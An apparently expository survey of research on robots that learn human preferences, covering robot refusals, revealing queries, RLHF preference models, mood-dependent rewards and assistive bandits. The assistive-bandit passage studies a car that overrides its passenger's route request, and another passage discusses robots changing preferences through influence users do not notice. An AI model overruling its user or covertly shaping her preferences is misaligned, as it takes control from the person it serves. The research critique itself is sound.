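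The human request was identical in both videos, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier ones. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, and the experiment compared a question with a refusal that explicitly reminded the person that stealing is forbidden. The question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less so. A third group that saw the request and no reply would have helped distinguish these explanations. In the journal version, Jackson and Williams (2022) also point out that the video with the question ends too early. In a full conversation, the person would pick a cash box and the robot would then refuse, which they think would reduce the difference between the groups but not remove it.

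The table gives the Bayes factors for all four experiments. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the predicted effect exists than if it doesn't, and researchers usually call anything above 100 decisive.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Own moral judgement | Belief about the robot's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written story, 2018 | 47 | before and after only | 1,069 | 1,319 |
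| Written story, 2018 | 60 | "destroy" or "inspect" | 107 | 9,398 |
| Video, 2019 | 58 | "knock over" or "inspect" | 310 | 331 |
| Cash box video, 2020 | 80 | question or refusal | 19 | 12,924 |

These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. In every experiment, the evidence is stronger for a change in what people believe about the robot than for a change in their own moral judgement, and in the cash box experiment it is much stronger.

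The remedy has practical limits. An order such as "take the thing to the place" may have hundreds of meanings, too many to simulate or list aloud. The robot may also pick the wrong meaning if the person meant a third vase that its camera can't see. Refusals also need some tact. *Agency and Influence*, a doctoral thesis (Jackson, 2022), presents evidence that a robot should match the politeness of its refusal to the severity of the request.

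The same remedy would be harder to apply to preference queries. DIARC can leave out a forbidden option because a designer has specified what is forbidden, but a robot learning a person's preferences asks because it does not yet know which options the person would reject. When the commuter's car offers to overtake the van, the offer may well imply that overtaking is safe. Leaving that option out would avoid the implication, but the car would learn nothing about whether she wants to overtake. It could still check that each option is safe before offering it, or tell her that it offers some manoeuvres only to learn her preferences.

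### What people infer about the robot's learning

People also use a robot's questions to judge how much it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. The robot is confident from earlier answers that its user wants the dishes stacked, but it is unsure how high above the table to carry them. If it chooses its next question only for information gain, it may ask the user to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that leaves them unstacked. The user then wrongly concludes that the robot still doesn't know whether to stack the dishes.

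Their model contains both the robot's usual probability distribution over the person's preference weights and the person's probability distribution over what the robot has learned. No one watching the robot can track a full distribution over weights, so Habibian and colleagues summarize the robot's learning in a short list of numbers, z. For each feature, z contains the average value the robot would produce if it acted now and the standard deviation, which shows how unsure the robot is.

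The person is assumed to expect questions that resemble the robot's current state of learning:

P(question Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the features across the question's options. The person combines this with Bayes' rule, using only the last few questions and assuming the robot's learning is constant across them.

Suppose stacking distance is 0 when the dishes are stacked and 1 when they end up in the wrong place, and height also runs from 0 to 1. The robot has learned to stack, so its averages are 0 for stacking distance and 0.5 for height, with standard deviations of 0 and 0.3. Its question shows one movement with a stacking distance of 0 and a height of 0.2, and another with a stacking distance of 1 and a height of 0.8. Across the two movements, stacking distance has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the height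 values match what the robot has learned. The squared difference is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives a score of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A robot that was unsure about both features, with values matching the question, would score 1. Leaving aside a normalizing constant, a user who started at even odds would now think it 62% likely that the robot was unsure about stacking, and 82% likely after three such questions.

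A *revealing* question is one that maximizes the probability the person gives to the correct z. In the dishes example, both options would stack the dishes, while their heights varied. Such a question may teach the robot nothing, since two movements that each go up and down can have the same average height. Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question that maximizes a sum:

information gain + λ × (person's probability for the correct z)

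A larger λ makes the robot put more weight on showing what it has learned. They prove that if a person has fixed preferences and answers consistently, the robot gradually moves towards questions chosen only to show what it has learned, because it has less and less left to learn.

The proof assumes that the person's preferences are static. If they change after the robot has become confident, its questions may show the person an out-of-date estimate. That might at least help the person notice the mistake, which would be harder if the robot chose its questions only for information gain.

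In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask about three features: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it finished above a bowl. Each person saw six sets of three questions and rated on a five-point scale how well the robot understood each preference. When the robot was unsure only about height, they rated it as less sure about height than about the other two. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated it as less sure about those than about the bowl. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). A second survey, also of 50 people, found no significant difference between questions that conveyed the robot's learning about all the features together and questions that dealt with one at a time.

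The first survey used only revealing questions, so it shows that people can interpret questions that a robot has designed to reveal what it has learned. In simulations and in-person studies, robots using the combined criterion learned as fast as those using information gain alone and also conveyed what they had learned. The simulations are weaker evidence for the second result, because the simulated people interpreted questions using the same model that the robot used to choose them.

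In this model, a question changes the person's belief about the robot but not their preferences. The changed belief could still affect their next answer. Suppose the user is now convinced that the robot doesn't understand stacking, and has to choose between a low movement that leaves the dishes unstacked and a high one that stacks them. She might choose the high one to teach the robot about stacking, which it already understands, and the robot would take her choice as a sign that she doesn't mind the height. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people did adjust their answers, sometimes against their own judgement, because they believed the answers would train a machine.

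### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's answers on purpose. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a machine learns a reward function from people's comparisons and then learns to behave in ways that score well. Like the softmax learner in the commuter's car, an RLHF system needs a preference model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their answers. Researchers usually try to make this model fit people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer as the model assumes.

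They considered three preference models, which differ in what a person is supposed to judge when comparing two short stretches of behaviour:

- *partial return*: the total reward collected during the stretch
- *regret*: how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones
- *change in expected return*: how much better or worse off the machine ended up, counting both the reward collected and its prospects afterwards

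One of their tasks involves a vehicle on a grid, which loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip the vehicle makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends up eleven moves from the goal. In another it makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing. The first clip earns −2 and the second −3, so under the partial return model a person has a 73% chance of preferring the first. The regret model compares each clip with the best possible total from the start, which is 40 points. After the direct route the vehicle can still total 40, but after the detour it can total at most 37, a regret of 3. Under this model the person has a 95% chance of preferring the direct route. The two models therefore predict opposite preferences from the same reward function, and a machine that assumes the wrong one could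 conclude that the person doesn't care about coins.

Regret and change in expected return are equivalent when chance plays no part. They differ when it does, as in a version of the task where a tunnel takes the vehicle to a random exit and one exit has a sheep on it, which loses 50 points. A reckless trip through the tunnel that happens to end well is rated good by change in expected return but bad by regret.

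Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they showed people each clip's calculated regret or partial return while they were choosing. This brought answers close to the target model, but it requires already knowing the reward function, so it is a proof of concept. In the second, they trained people to follow a particular model, and answers again closely matched whichever model was taught. On a new task, however, people trained on one of the models did not conform to it at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

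The stated aim was to change how people use their reward function when they answer, without changing the reward function itself. The experiments are consistent with that, since the researchers set the points for coins, moves and goals and kept them fixed. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that training would leave a person's *own* wants unchanged. No participant had a personal stake in the vehicle's coins. If someone rides in a car every day, practice in judging its manoeuvres by regret might change which parts of the journey she pays attention to and, in time, what she cares about. Choosing something can also make people like it more, so an intervention that changes which option she picks might eventually change her preferences.

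The method could also hide flaws in the models while appearing to succeed. If people naturally judge a ride in a way that none of the models describes, their odd answers are evidence that the models are wrong, and training them to answer differently removes that evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research that treats human feedback as a kind of survey, in which the answers depend partly on the design of the questions. On that view, a designer who changes the question should still check what it now measures.

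### From changed behaviour to changed preferences

In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton (2022) make the much broader claim that a robot that learns someone's preferences and adapts to them will also change those preferences. Their reasoning is that an adaptive robot changes what its user does, and what people do shapes what they come to want.

Franklin and Ashton support the first step with a range of studies. People were more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a computer tablet, and interacted longer with a robot than with a computer. Men were more likely to give money to a robot that presented as female. People also reacted more positively to a robot that belonged to their own group. Franklin and Ashton attribute much of this influence to the robot's physical body, which triggers the social responses people have to one another.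 Williams (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, likewise warns that embodiment encourages trust and compliance, so people may listen to robots they shouldn't. The evidence for this step is fairly good, at least for behaviour while the robot is present.

In one of the studies they cite, by Nicole Salomons and colleagues (2018), participants gave a preliminary answer, saw the answers of a group of robots, and changed their own to match. This resembles the way people conform to human groups, but it does not show that anyone's preferences changed. Participants may have changed their beliefs because they thought the robots knew better, or perhaps changed only their answers to avoid being the odd one out. Asking them again in private, with the robots gone, would help to distinguish these explanations.

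The second step has much less evidence behind it. Franklin and Ashton rely on Ariely and Norton's argument that actions create preferences. They first say that behaviour *can* lead to new preferences, which the better free-choice experiments support. They then say that a robot which changes behaviour "can and will" change preferences, and conclude that *any* change in behaviour caused by a robot results in new ones. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's lottery experiment found no change in preferences, and Sharot's blind-choice experiment found one only when people believed the choice was their own.

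Sharot's result is more relevant to robots. If a user takes a different route because the robot told her to, she can attribute the change to the robot and has little reason to decide that she likes the route. If the robot gets her to take the new route and believe it was her own idea, she is more like the people who did change their preferences. The second step may therefore hold best for influence that the user doesn't notice, which is also the kind most likely to be manipulative.

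Franklin and Ashton also observe that a person's preferences can vary with the social norms of the group they are in, and that it is hard to say which preference is the true one. This supports their view that preferences are changeable, but it complicates their argument. If someone prefers one thing around a robot and another at home, the robot may have brought out a preference that lasts only while they are with it. Franklin and Ashton describe no experiment that could show a robot had created a new preference. Such an experiment would need to have robots steer the behaviour of some people but not others, then compare what both groups chose once the robots had gone.

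## Drivers whose mood shifts between questions

Suppose a car learns how its owner likes to drive by showing her clips of traffic and asking after each one whether she would rather make a fast or a slow manoeuvre. She picks the fast option 20% of the time when she is calm and 80% of the time when she is rushed. She is calm at the start of every clip, but if the clip shows another car cutting in front of her, there is a 70% chance she feels rushed by the time she answers.

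The car's designer has made the static-preference assumption, so the car looks for one reward function that fits all her answers. If half of the clips contain a cut-in, she is rushed for 35% of the questions, and she picks the fast option 41% of the time:

(0.35 × 0.8) + (0.65 × 0.2) = 0.41

Under the softmax choice model, the difference between the two options' rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, here ln(0.41 / 0.59), or about −0.36. The car therefore infers that she slightly prefers to drive slowly. If 90% of the clips contain a cut-in, she is rushed for 63% of the questions and picks the fast option about 58% of the time, so the car infers that she slightly prefers to drive fast.

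| | Picks the fast option | Reward of fast minus reward of slow |
|---|---|---|
| Driver when calm | 20% | −1.39 |
| Driver when rushed | 80% | +1.39 |
| Learned from clips with 50% cut-ins | 41% | −0.36 |
| Learned from clips with 90% cut-ins | 58% | +0.31 |

The driver is the same in both cases, and only the clips differ. The learned weight on speed changes sign once cut-ins make up more than about 71% of the clips. Asking more questions only narrows the estimate around a wrong value. After 1,000 answers to the first set of clips, the 95% interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.49 to −0.24, far from either of her real values. Active query selection adds to the problem because it chooses clips for how informative her answers will be, without keeping the share of cut-ins close to that on her commute.

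*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) works out what such a learner computes in general when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects an answer but that the learner doesn't observe, such as who is answering. A softmax learner that fits one score per option ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from the one given by averaging the person's preferences. Suppose the driver is rushed for three quarters of the questions and calm for the rest. She prefers the fast option by 1 when rushed and the slow option by 5 when calm. On average she prefers the slow option by 0.5, but she picks the fast option 55% of the time, so the learner ranks the fast one first. The strength of her preference when calm has little effect, because she can't pick the slow option more than 100% of the time.

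### A separate reward for each mood

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, replaced the single reward function with several. They assume that a driver is always in one of a few modes, which they also call moods, and that each mode j has its own weights on the features of a trajectory:

R_j(ξ) = ω_j · Φ(ξ)

Within a mode, the driver answers according to the softmax choice model as usual. The new part is a rule for how she changes mode. After each stretch of driving ξ, every mode receives a score, its mode-utility:

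U_j(ξ) = β_j · Φ(ξ)

The weights β are separate from ω, and the robot has to learn both. Together they make up the driver's reward dynamics. Basu and colleagues explain the mode-utility with a calm driver who has just been cut up. She thinks that if she had been aggressive, she would have kept closer to the car in front and left no room for anyone to squeeze in, and so she becomes aggressive. She might also stay calm, so the model makes the change random:

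P(next mode is j | current mode is i, ξ) = (1/Z) × G_ij × exp(U_j(ξ)) / (sum of exp(U_m(ξ)) over all modes m)

Here G_ij is the prior probability of moving from mode i to mode j, regardless of what has happened on the road, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The designer chooses the matrix G, and the robot does not learn it. If G allows no movement between modes, each driver keeps her initial mood. If G is uniform, she can move from any mood to any other, and only the last stretch of driving matters.

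A designer can also use G to forbid sudden jumps between moods. Suppose the moods are defensive, neutral and offensive, and a defensive driver is equally likely to stay defensive or become neutral but never turns offensive in one step. Her row of G is (0.5, 0.5, 0). After a cut-in, the mode-utilities alone would give the three moods probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying these by the matching entries in her row gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0, which rescale to 0.25, 0.75 and 0. She probably becomes neutral, even though the offensive mood has the highest mode-utility. A second cut-in could then make her offensive.

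The model doesn't separate reactive from spontaneous changes in mood. A trajectory contains the movements of the driver's car and the cars around it. A stranger cutting in on the motorway may change the driver's mood without the car having done anything to cause it. But the car contributed to the change if it left a gap that invited the stranger, or if it chose to show the driver a clip of a cut-in. Basu and colleagues are mainly interested in other drivers' behaviour, but the robot chooses the clips in their method, so during learning it causes any mood changes the clips produce.

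The paper's example of the aggressive driver also leaves open what has changed. She may have the same objective as before, a smooth trip without anyone pushing in, and have changed her strategy because she found that keeping a polite distance doesn't achieve it. The model would record a switch to a new reward function whether her objective or only her strategy had changed.

### Questions that continue from the last answer

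An ordinary comparison is too short to show a mood changing. Basu and colleagues therefore use hierarchical queries, or chains of linked questions. Each chain starts with a clip that needs no answer and is meant to put the driver in a particular mood. She then chooses between two continuations of the scene. The next question starts where her chosen clip ended and offers two more. What she sees in one part of the chain can therefore affect her answer in the next.

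The robot never observes her mood, so to find the probability of a pair of answers it has to add up every sequence of moods that could have produced them. Go back to the driver who picks the fast option 20% of the time when calm and 80% when rushed. The opening clip shows a cut-in, so she is rushed with probability 0.7. She picks the slow option, and in that clip another car cuts in, so she is again rushed with probability 0.7. This time she picks the fast option. There are four possible histories:

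| Mood at first question | Mood at second question | Probability of this history and both answers |
|---|---|---|
| calm | calm | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.014 |
| calm | rushed | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.134 |
| rushed | calm | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.008 |
| rushed | rushed | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.078 |

The total is about 0.236, and more than half of it comes from the history in which a calm driver became rushed. The robot calculates this total for each candidate set of reward dynamics and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. This raises the probability of candidates in which drivers often go from calm to rushed after a cut-in. The robot doesn't have to decide which mood the driver was in.

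To keep the calculation manageable, Basu and colleagues tested only chains with two questions, two modes and a uniform G. With a uniform G, the driver's mood at the second question depends on the clip just before it and not on her earlier mood. The sum over histories then becomes a product of two probabilities, that she answers "slow" after the first clip (0.38) and that she answers "fast" after the second (0.62). Her first answer affects the second only by determining which clip she watches next. But anger often lasts, and when it does, her first answer is also evidence about her mood at the second question. The tested version doesn't use that evidence.

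*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes a related criticism of distributional preference learning, which tries to deal with hidden context by estimating a range of scores for each option. Because the method estimates each range separately, it doesn't account for which answers came from the same person. It might show that drivers disagree about overtaking and about tailgating, but not that the same drivers like both. The general form of Basu and colleagues' model can represent such links between a driver's answers if the designer picks a G under which moods persist.

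The chains also rest on the assumption that the opening clip resets the driver's mood. If a driver is still annoyed by the previous chain when a new one begins, the robot will attribute her annoyance to the wrong clip.

### Why volume removal picks poor questions

Basu and colleagues choose each chain by expected volume removal. The robot keeps a weight on every candidate set of reward dynamics. After a pair of answers, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to those answers, so the total weight shrinks. The amount lost is the volume removed, and the robot asks the chain for which it expects to lose the most:

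maximize the expected value of 1 − P(both answers | ω, β, chain)

Two questions with two options each have four possible pairs of answers. If the robot's current estimate gives each pair a 25% chance, the expected volume removed is 0.75, the highest possible value. If the estimate gives one pair a 70% chance and the others 10% each, it is 0.48. With this method, the robot therefore looks for chains whose answers it can't predict.

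But the robot can also fail to predict an answer because the question is meaningless. Suppose each question offers two identical clips. Under every candidate, each pair of answers has a 25% chance, so the expected volume removed is again 0.75. Whatever the driver taps, every candidate's weight falls to a quarter of what it was, which removes three quarters of the volume. But the candidates' relative weights haven't changed, so the robot has learned nothing.

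Bıyık and colleagues proved this flaw for single questions, where identical options always reach the best possible score, 1 − 1/K for K options. They think the method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum before it finds the useless one. Basu and colleagues searched a fixed list of 10,000 randomly generated chains, which may contain few exact duplicates, but clips that look nearly the same score nearly as well. Such clips do extra harm in a chain, because a driver who can't tell two clips apart will tap one arbitrarily, and the next question continues from it.

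Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's. Bıyık and colleagues compared the methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Basu and colleagues' model would work with information gain too, since it only needs a probability for each pair of answers.

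Neither method penalises changes in the driver's mood. In Basu and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned the reward for a mode faster when the driver spent more time in that mode. To learn how someone wants to be driven when she is angry, the robot needs answers that she gives while angry. A method that selects clips only for how much the robot learns from them could therefore favour clips that annoy her.

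### Five simulated drivers and ten real ones

In the driving simulator, five features described each trajectory: distance from the edges of the road, speed, distance from the lane centres, distance from other cars, and alignment with the road. Basu and colleagues gave each simulated driver known weights for two modes and for moving between them. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

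They started with "oracle" drivers, who always choose the likelier option and always move to the likelier mode. In a test with random numbers in place of driving clips, the learned weights for five oracles approached the true ones, even though the robot chose its questions at random. With driving clips, the robot learned faster with active selection than with random selection, but the difference was clear for only one of the two modes. The robot also succeeded with five noisy drivers, who chose with softmax probabilities. These runs lasted up to 2,000 chains, and the robot was slowest to learn the weights that govern mode changes, which a static learner lacks.

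The simulated drivers all followed the model exactly, so their results show that the method can recover reward dynamics from someone who has them, given enough answers. The user study examined whether real people have them.

Basu and colleagues recruited ten people. They first learned general reward dynamics from 50 chains and used them as a starting point for each participant, so that the car would drive roughly legally from the start. After the learning stage, each participant watched an opening clip, intended to set a mood, followed by five continuations. Two showed the best driving according to the participant's two learned rewards. Two more came from randomly altered copies of those rewards, and the fifth came from a much more heavily altered copy. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale.

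Participants rated the two continuations based on the learned rewards significantly higher than the others. But the two rewards were hardly different. When Basu and colleagues calculated the reward that each mode would give to a trajectory with average features, the two values differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the participant. Participants sometimes preferred the driving learned for one mode and sometimes that learned for the other, but their ratings did not depend significantly on the mode.

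The percentage is a rough measure because it compares the rewards at a single point. If one mode put more weight on speed and the other put more on distance from other cars, the two differences could cancel out. This probably didn't happen, since Basu and colleagues also report that the weights were very close.

The paper gives two explanations. First, legal driving is a small part of all possible driving, and almost everyone wants to go reasonably fast without hitting anything, so two rewards that both describe legal driving are bound to be similar. The robot would need many more questions to tell them apart. Second, a simple simulator may not make anyone angry or frustrated, because a person who watches one coloured car cut in front of another on a screen has lost no time and been in no danger. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't test them because it neither measured participants'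 moods nor included a task with a wider range of acceptable behaviour.

The study with people therefore supports only the conclusion that the method learned driving they liked. It doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed between questions. Nor does it establish the main claim, that two rewards describe a driver better than one. For that, participants would have had to compare the driving with that of a car that had learned a single static reward from the same answers. They compared it only with altered copies, which a good static reward would probably have beaten too. Basu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simulations and user studies demonstrate that the framework can efficiently learn dynamic preferences. The simulations do support that conclusion, but only for artificial drivers.

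The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference, because it tested ten people, used mild clips and began from a starting point that pulled both rewards towards the same legal driving. Its results therefore also don't show that drivers' moods have no effect on their preferences.

### Whether answers can reveal two moods at all

Even with unlimited answers, a robot might be unable to work out a driver's moods. If two settings of its model's parameters produce the same pattern of answers, the robot can't determine which is right. A model is identifiable if different settings always produce different patterns.

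Calling the calm mode "1" and the rushed mode "2", or the reverse, makes no difference to the answers. Basu and colleagues fix the labels by requiring that the first β weight be larger for mode 1 than for mode 2.

A more serious one comes from Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*. Their construction can be applied to two drivers who can overtake, tailgate or hang back. Each driver has two moods and spends half her time in each. The numbers below are the exponentials of the rewards, so each driver picks an option with probability proportional to its number.

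| | Overtake | Tailgate | Hang back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first mood | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana, second mood | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Bea, first mood | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Bea, second mood | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

Ana has a bold mood and a cautious one. Bea likes overtaking and dislikes tailgating in one mood, and the reverse in the other. When a robot offers any two of the three options (overtaking, tailgating and hanging back), both drivers pick each option exactly half of the time. Ana, for example, overtakes rather than hanging back 80% of the time in her bold mood and 20% in her cautious one, which averages 50%. A robot that asks only two-option questions can't tell the drivers apart from each other or from someone who doesn't care. It can tell Ana from Bea by offering all three options at once, because Ana then hangs back 39% of the time and Bea 19%.

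Basu and colleagues cite this work as showing that pairwise comparisons can reveal only a single reward function. They hope to get around this limit by modelling changes of mood, and the example suggests why that could work. Suppose a clip of a cut-in makes the first mood 70% likely for both drivers. Ana now chooses tailgating over hanging back 62% of the time and Bea 38% of the time, so the clip has separated two drivers whose answers were identical before. Linked answers would also help. If each driver stayed in one mood for two questions, Ana would choose overtaking over hanging back and then tailgating over hanging back 34% of the time, compared with 16% for Bea. The example is not a proof, and Basu and colleagues say that identifiability in their setting needs further research.

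The limit is also less strict than they suggest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with two modes and at least five options, pairwise comparisons identify both sets of rewards in almost every case. The exceptions have measure zero, so someone who drew the rewards and proportions at random would have no chance of hitting one. The example of Ana and Bea depends on equally common moods and rewards that exactly mirror each other, conditions that real drivers are unlikely to meet.

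The theorem is of limited help to a robot because it assumes that the robot knows the exact probability of every choice, which would take unlimited answers. The robot could also need a very large number of answers for a driver who is merely close to one of the exceptions. The theorem covers only two modes, in fixed proportions that don't depend on what the driver has just seen.

A robot can avoid relying on luck by asking richer questions. Chierichetti and colleagues proved that when two moods are equally common, choices from sets of two and three options always identify them. They also found a counterexample for a person who spends two thirds of her time in one mood, though *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) showed that such failures are negligibly rare. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) showed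 that two moods can always be identified if people rank their top three options, rank sets of four, or choose from sets of two, three and four.

Identifying two modes doesn't explain what they are. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns researchers to interpret the parameters of such models very carefully. A robot may find that two reward functions fit a driver's answers much better than one, but the designer names them "calm" and "rushed". They might equally be "daytime" and "night", or the first ten questions and the last ten.

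### Learning several rewards without the moods, and moods without the questions

Two years later, Bıyık and Sadigh, who had both worked on the driving study, took part in a project that dropped the model of changing moods altogether. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, assume that each answer comes from one of several fixed reward functions, chosen at random in unknown proportions. People rank a whole set of trajectories instead of comparing two. To guarantee that M reward functions are identifiable in nearly all cases, each ranking must contain K trajectories such that

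M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Two reward functions therefore need rankings of six trajectories, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six reward functions.

Their simulations reproduce the failure of a static learner on a larger scale. For each of 100 simulated pairs of people with different rewards, the robot received 15 rankings from a mixture of the two. A learner that assumed one reward typically made no progress, and its average error grew because of pairs whose rewards were far apart. A learner that assumed two rewards improved steadily. When Myers and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions for a simulated moon lander, volume removal did worse than picking questions at random. Information gain needed about 35% less data than random picking and 60% less than volume removal.

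They also tested the method on people in two studies. In the first, 24 participants ranked landings for a craft that was supposed either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the instruction changed at random from one question to the next. In the second, pairs of participants with their own views about where a robot should put a banana took turns, in random order, ranking its movements. In both studies, questions chosen by information gain led to faster learning than random questions. Neither study involved one person whose own wants had changed, because the experimenters dictated the preferences in the first and the preferences in the second belonged to two different people.

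A model of this kind would only partly help with the driver from the start of this section. Given suitable rankings, it could learn both her calm and her rushed rewards. But it would estimate that she is rushed 35% of the time from one set of clips and 63% of the time from the other, because her mood still depends on what the car shows her. It also could not predict that a cut-in is about to change her mind. Finally, the method assumes that her mood stays the same while she ranks six clips, which takes longer than choosing between two.

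Other researchers try to recover changing rewards without asking questions, using only demonstrations (recordings of what someone does). This is hard because, if the reward can be different at every moment, infinitely many sequences of rewards fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows these down by looking for the sequence with the fewest changes. That seems reasonable for a mood that lasts for most of a journey, but could mislead if a driver's mood changes at every junction.

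*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents PRISM, which is meant to learn several rewards, when someone switches between them, and what in their past triggered the switch. The paper criticizes an earlier method in which the next goal depends only on the current one, because that method can't represent fatigue or other effects that build up over time. Basu and colleagues' model of a driver has a similarly short memory, since her next mood depends only on her current mood and the last clip. A model of the commuter who loses patience over ten minutes behind a slow van needs a longer memory, because no single minute of the drive differs much from the one before. PRISM could in principle represent her, but it learns from observed behavior, so a designer would still have to find out whether a question from the car changes her mood the same way traffic does.

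## People who discover what they like by trying it

The driver in the last section knew how she liked to drive in each of her moods, but people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. A commuter who has just moved house may know from years of driving that she enjoys about half of her trips on a motorway, but have no idea whether she would like the back road. Even if her liking for the back road is stable, her estimate of it changes with every trip, and so do her requests to her self-driving car. Because the car does the driving, it partly controls what she learns about her own preferences.

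### A robot that can't see the reward

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled this situation by adapting the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each of which pays out at random from its own fixed distribution. The player has to find the best arm while losing as little as possible on the others. The loss is the regret:

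regret = sum over all rounds of (best arm's average reward − average reward of the arm pulled)

The assistive version has two players, a person and a robot. In each round:

1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave her.
2. The robot hears the request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot does not see the reward.

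The robot tries to maximize the person's reward, but her requests are its only evidence of what the rewards are. Chan and colleagues introduce the problem as one of preferences that change with experience, but in their model each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. The robot can therefore influence what the person believes she likes, but not what she actually likes.

Suppose the commuter enjoys 50% of motorway trips and knows it. She would enjoy 80% of trips on the back road, but she doesn't know that, and estimates the figure as

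(enjoyable back-road trips + 1) / (back-road trips + 2)

Her estimate starts at 50%. She always asks for the road with the higher estimate, or for the back road if the estimates are equal. The car has a correct model of how she learns. It initially gives equal probability to her enjoying 80% of back-road trips and to her enjoying only 20%.

| Trip | She asks for | Car takes | Does she enjoy it? | Her estimate for the back road afterwards | Car's probability of "80%" after her request |
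|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | back road | back road | no | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | motorway | motorway | yes | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | motorway | back road | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | back road | back road | yes | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | back road | back road | yes | 67% | 80% |

From her request on trip 2, the car can infer that she didn't enjoy trip 1, which is four times as likely if she dislikes the back road as if she likes it. The car learns nothing from her request on trip 3, because she hasn't taken the back road since trip 1. It then overrules her and takes the back road. When she asks for the back road on trip 4, the car can infer that she enjoyed trip 3, since another bad trip would have lowered her estimate to 25% and she would have asked for the motorway.

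If the car had obeyed her instead, she would have asked for the motorway on every trip after the first. A car might assume that she already knows which road she likes and asks for it 90% of the time. After one request for the back road and nine for the motorway, that car would put the odds that she prefers the motorway at about 43 million to one. The odds for a car that models her learning would stay at four to one, because all nine motorway requests follow from a single bad trip. If the car always obeys her, this commuter has a 25% chance of giving up the better road for good.

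### Why a better learner can make a worse team

Helping someone who knows what she wants is easy in theory. If she asks for the best arm more often than any other and her mistakes are independent, a robot can pull the arm she has asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total regret then stays finite however long they play. The regret of someone who learns from scratch, however, must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

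The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove that if she always asks for the arm that looks best so far, the pair can settle permanently on the worse arm in some problems. In their remedy, the robot pulls each arm at set times, which become rarer but never stop, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. The extra pulls correct her estimates, as the third trip did for the commuter. If she asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, the share of rounds the pair spends on worse arms falls to zero.

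The remedy carries no penalty for overruling the person, because the model counts only the rewards of the arms. A real passenger might object to being driven down a road she has just refused.

A person who learns well alone does not necessarily do best with a robot. Someone using a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift asks for the same arm again if it has just given a reward, and for a random other arm if it hasn't. Alone she does badly, because she leaves even the best arm whenever it gives no reward. But the robot can always infer from her next request whether the last pull gave a reward. It can therefore run the best known bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself, and Chan and colleagues prove that the team can match the lowest regret possible. The commuter's requests are less informative. For example, after trip 5 in the table, she would ask for the back road again whether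 or not she had enjoyed that trip.

Chan and colleagues also derive a general limit. If there are N arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, then the person's requests must carry at least this much information about which arm is best:

information in bits ≥ (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

With four arms, a robot can't get its error rate down to 10% unless the person's requests carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best. This is true however well the person would do alone.

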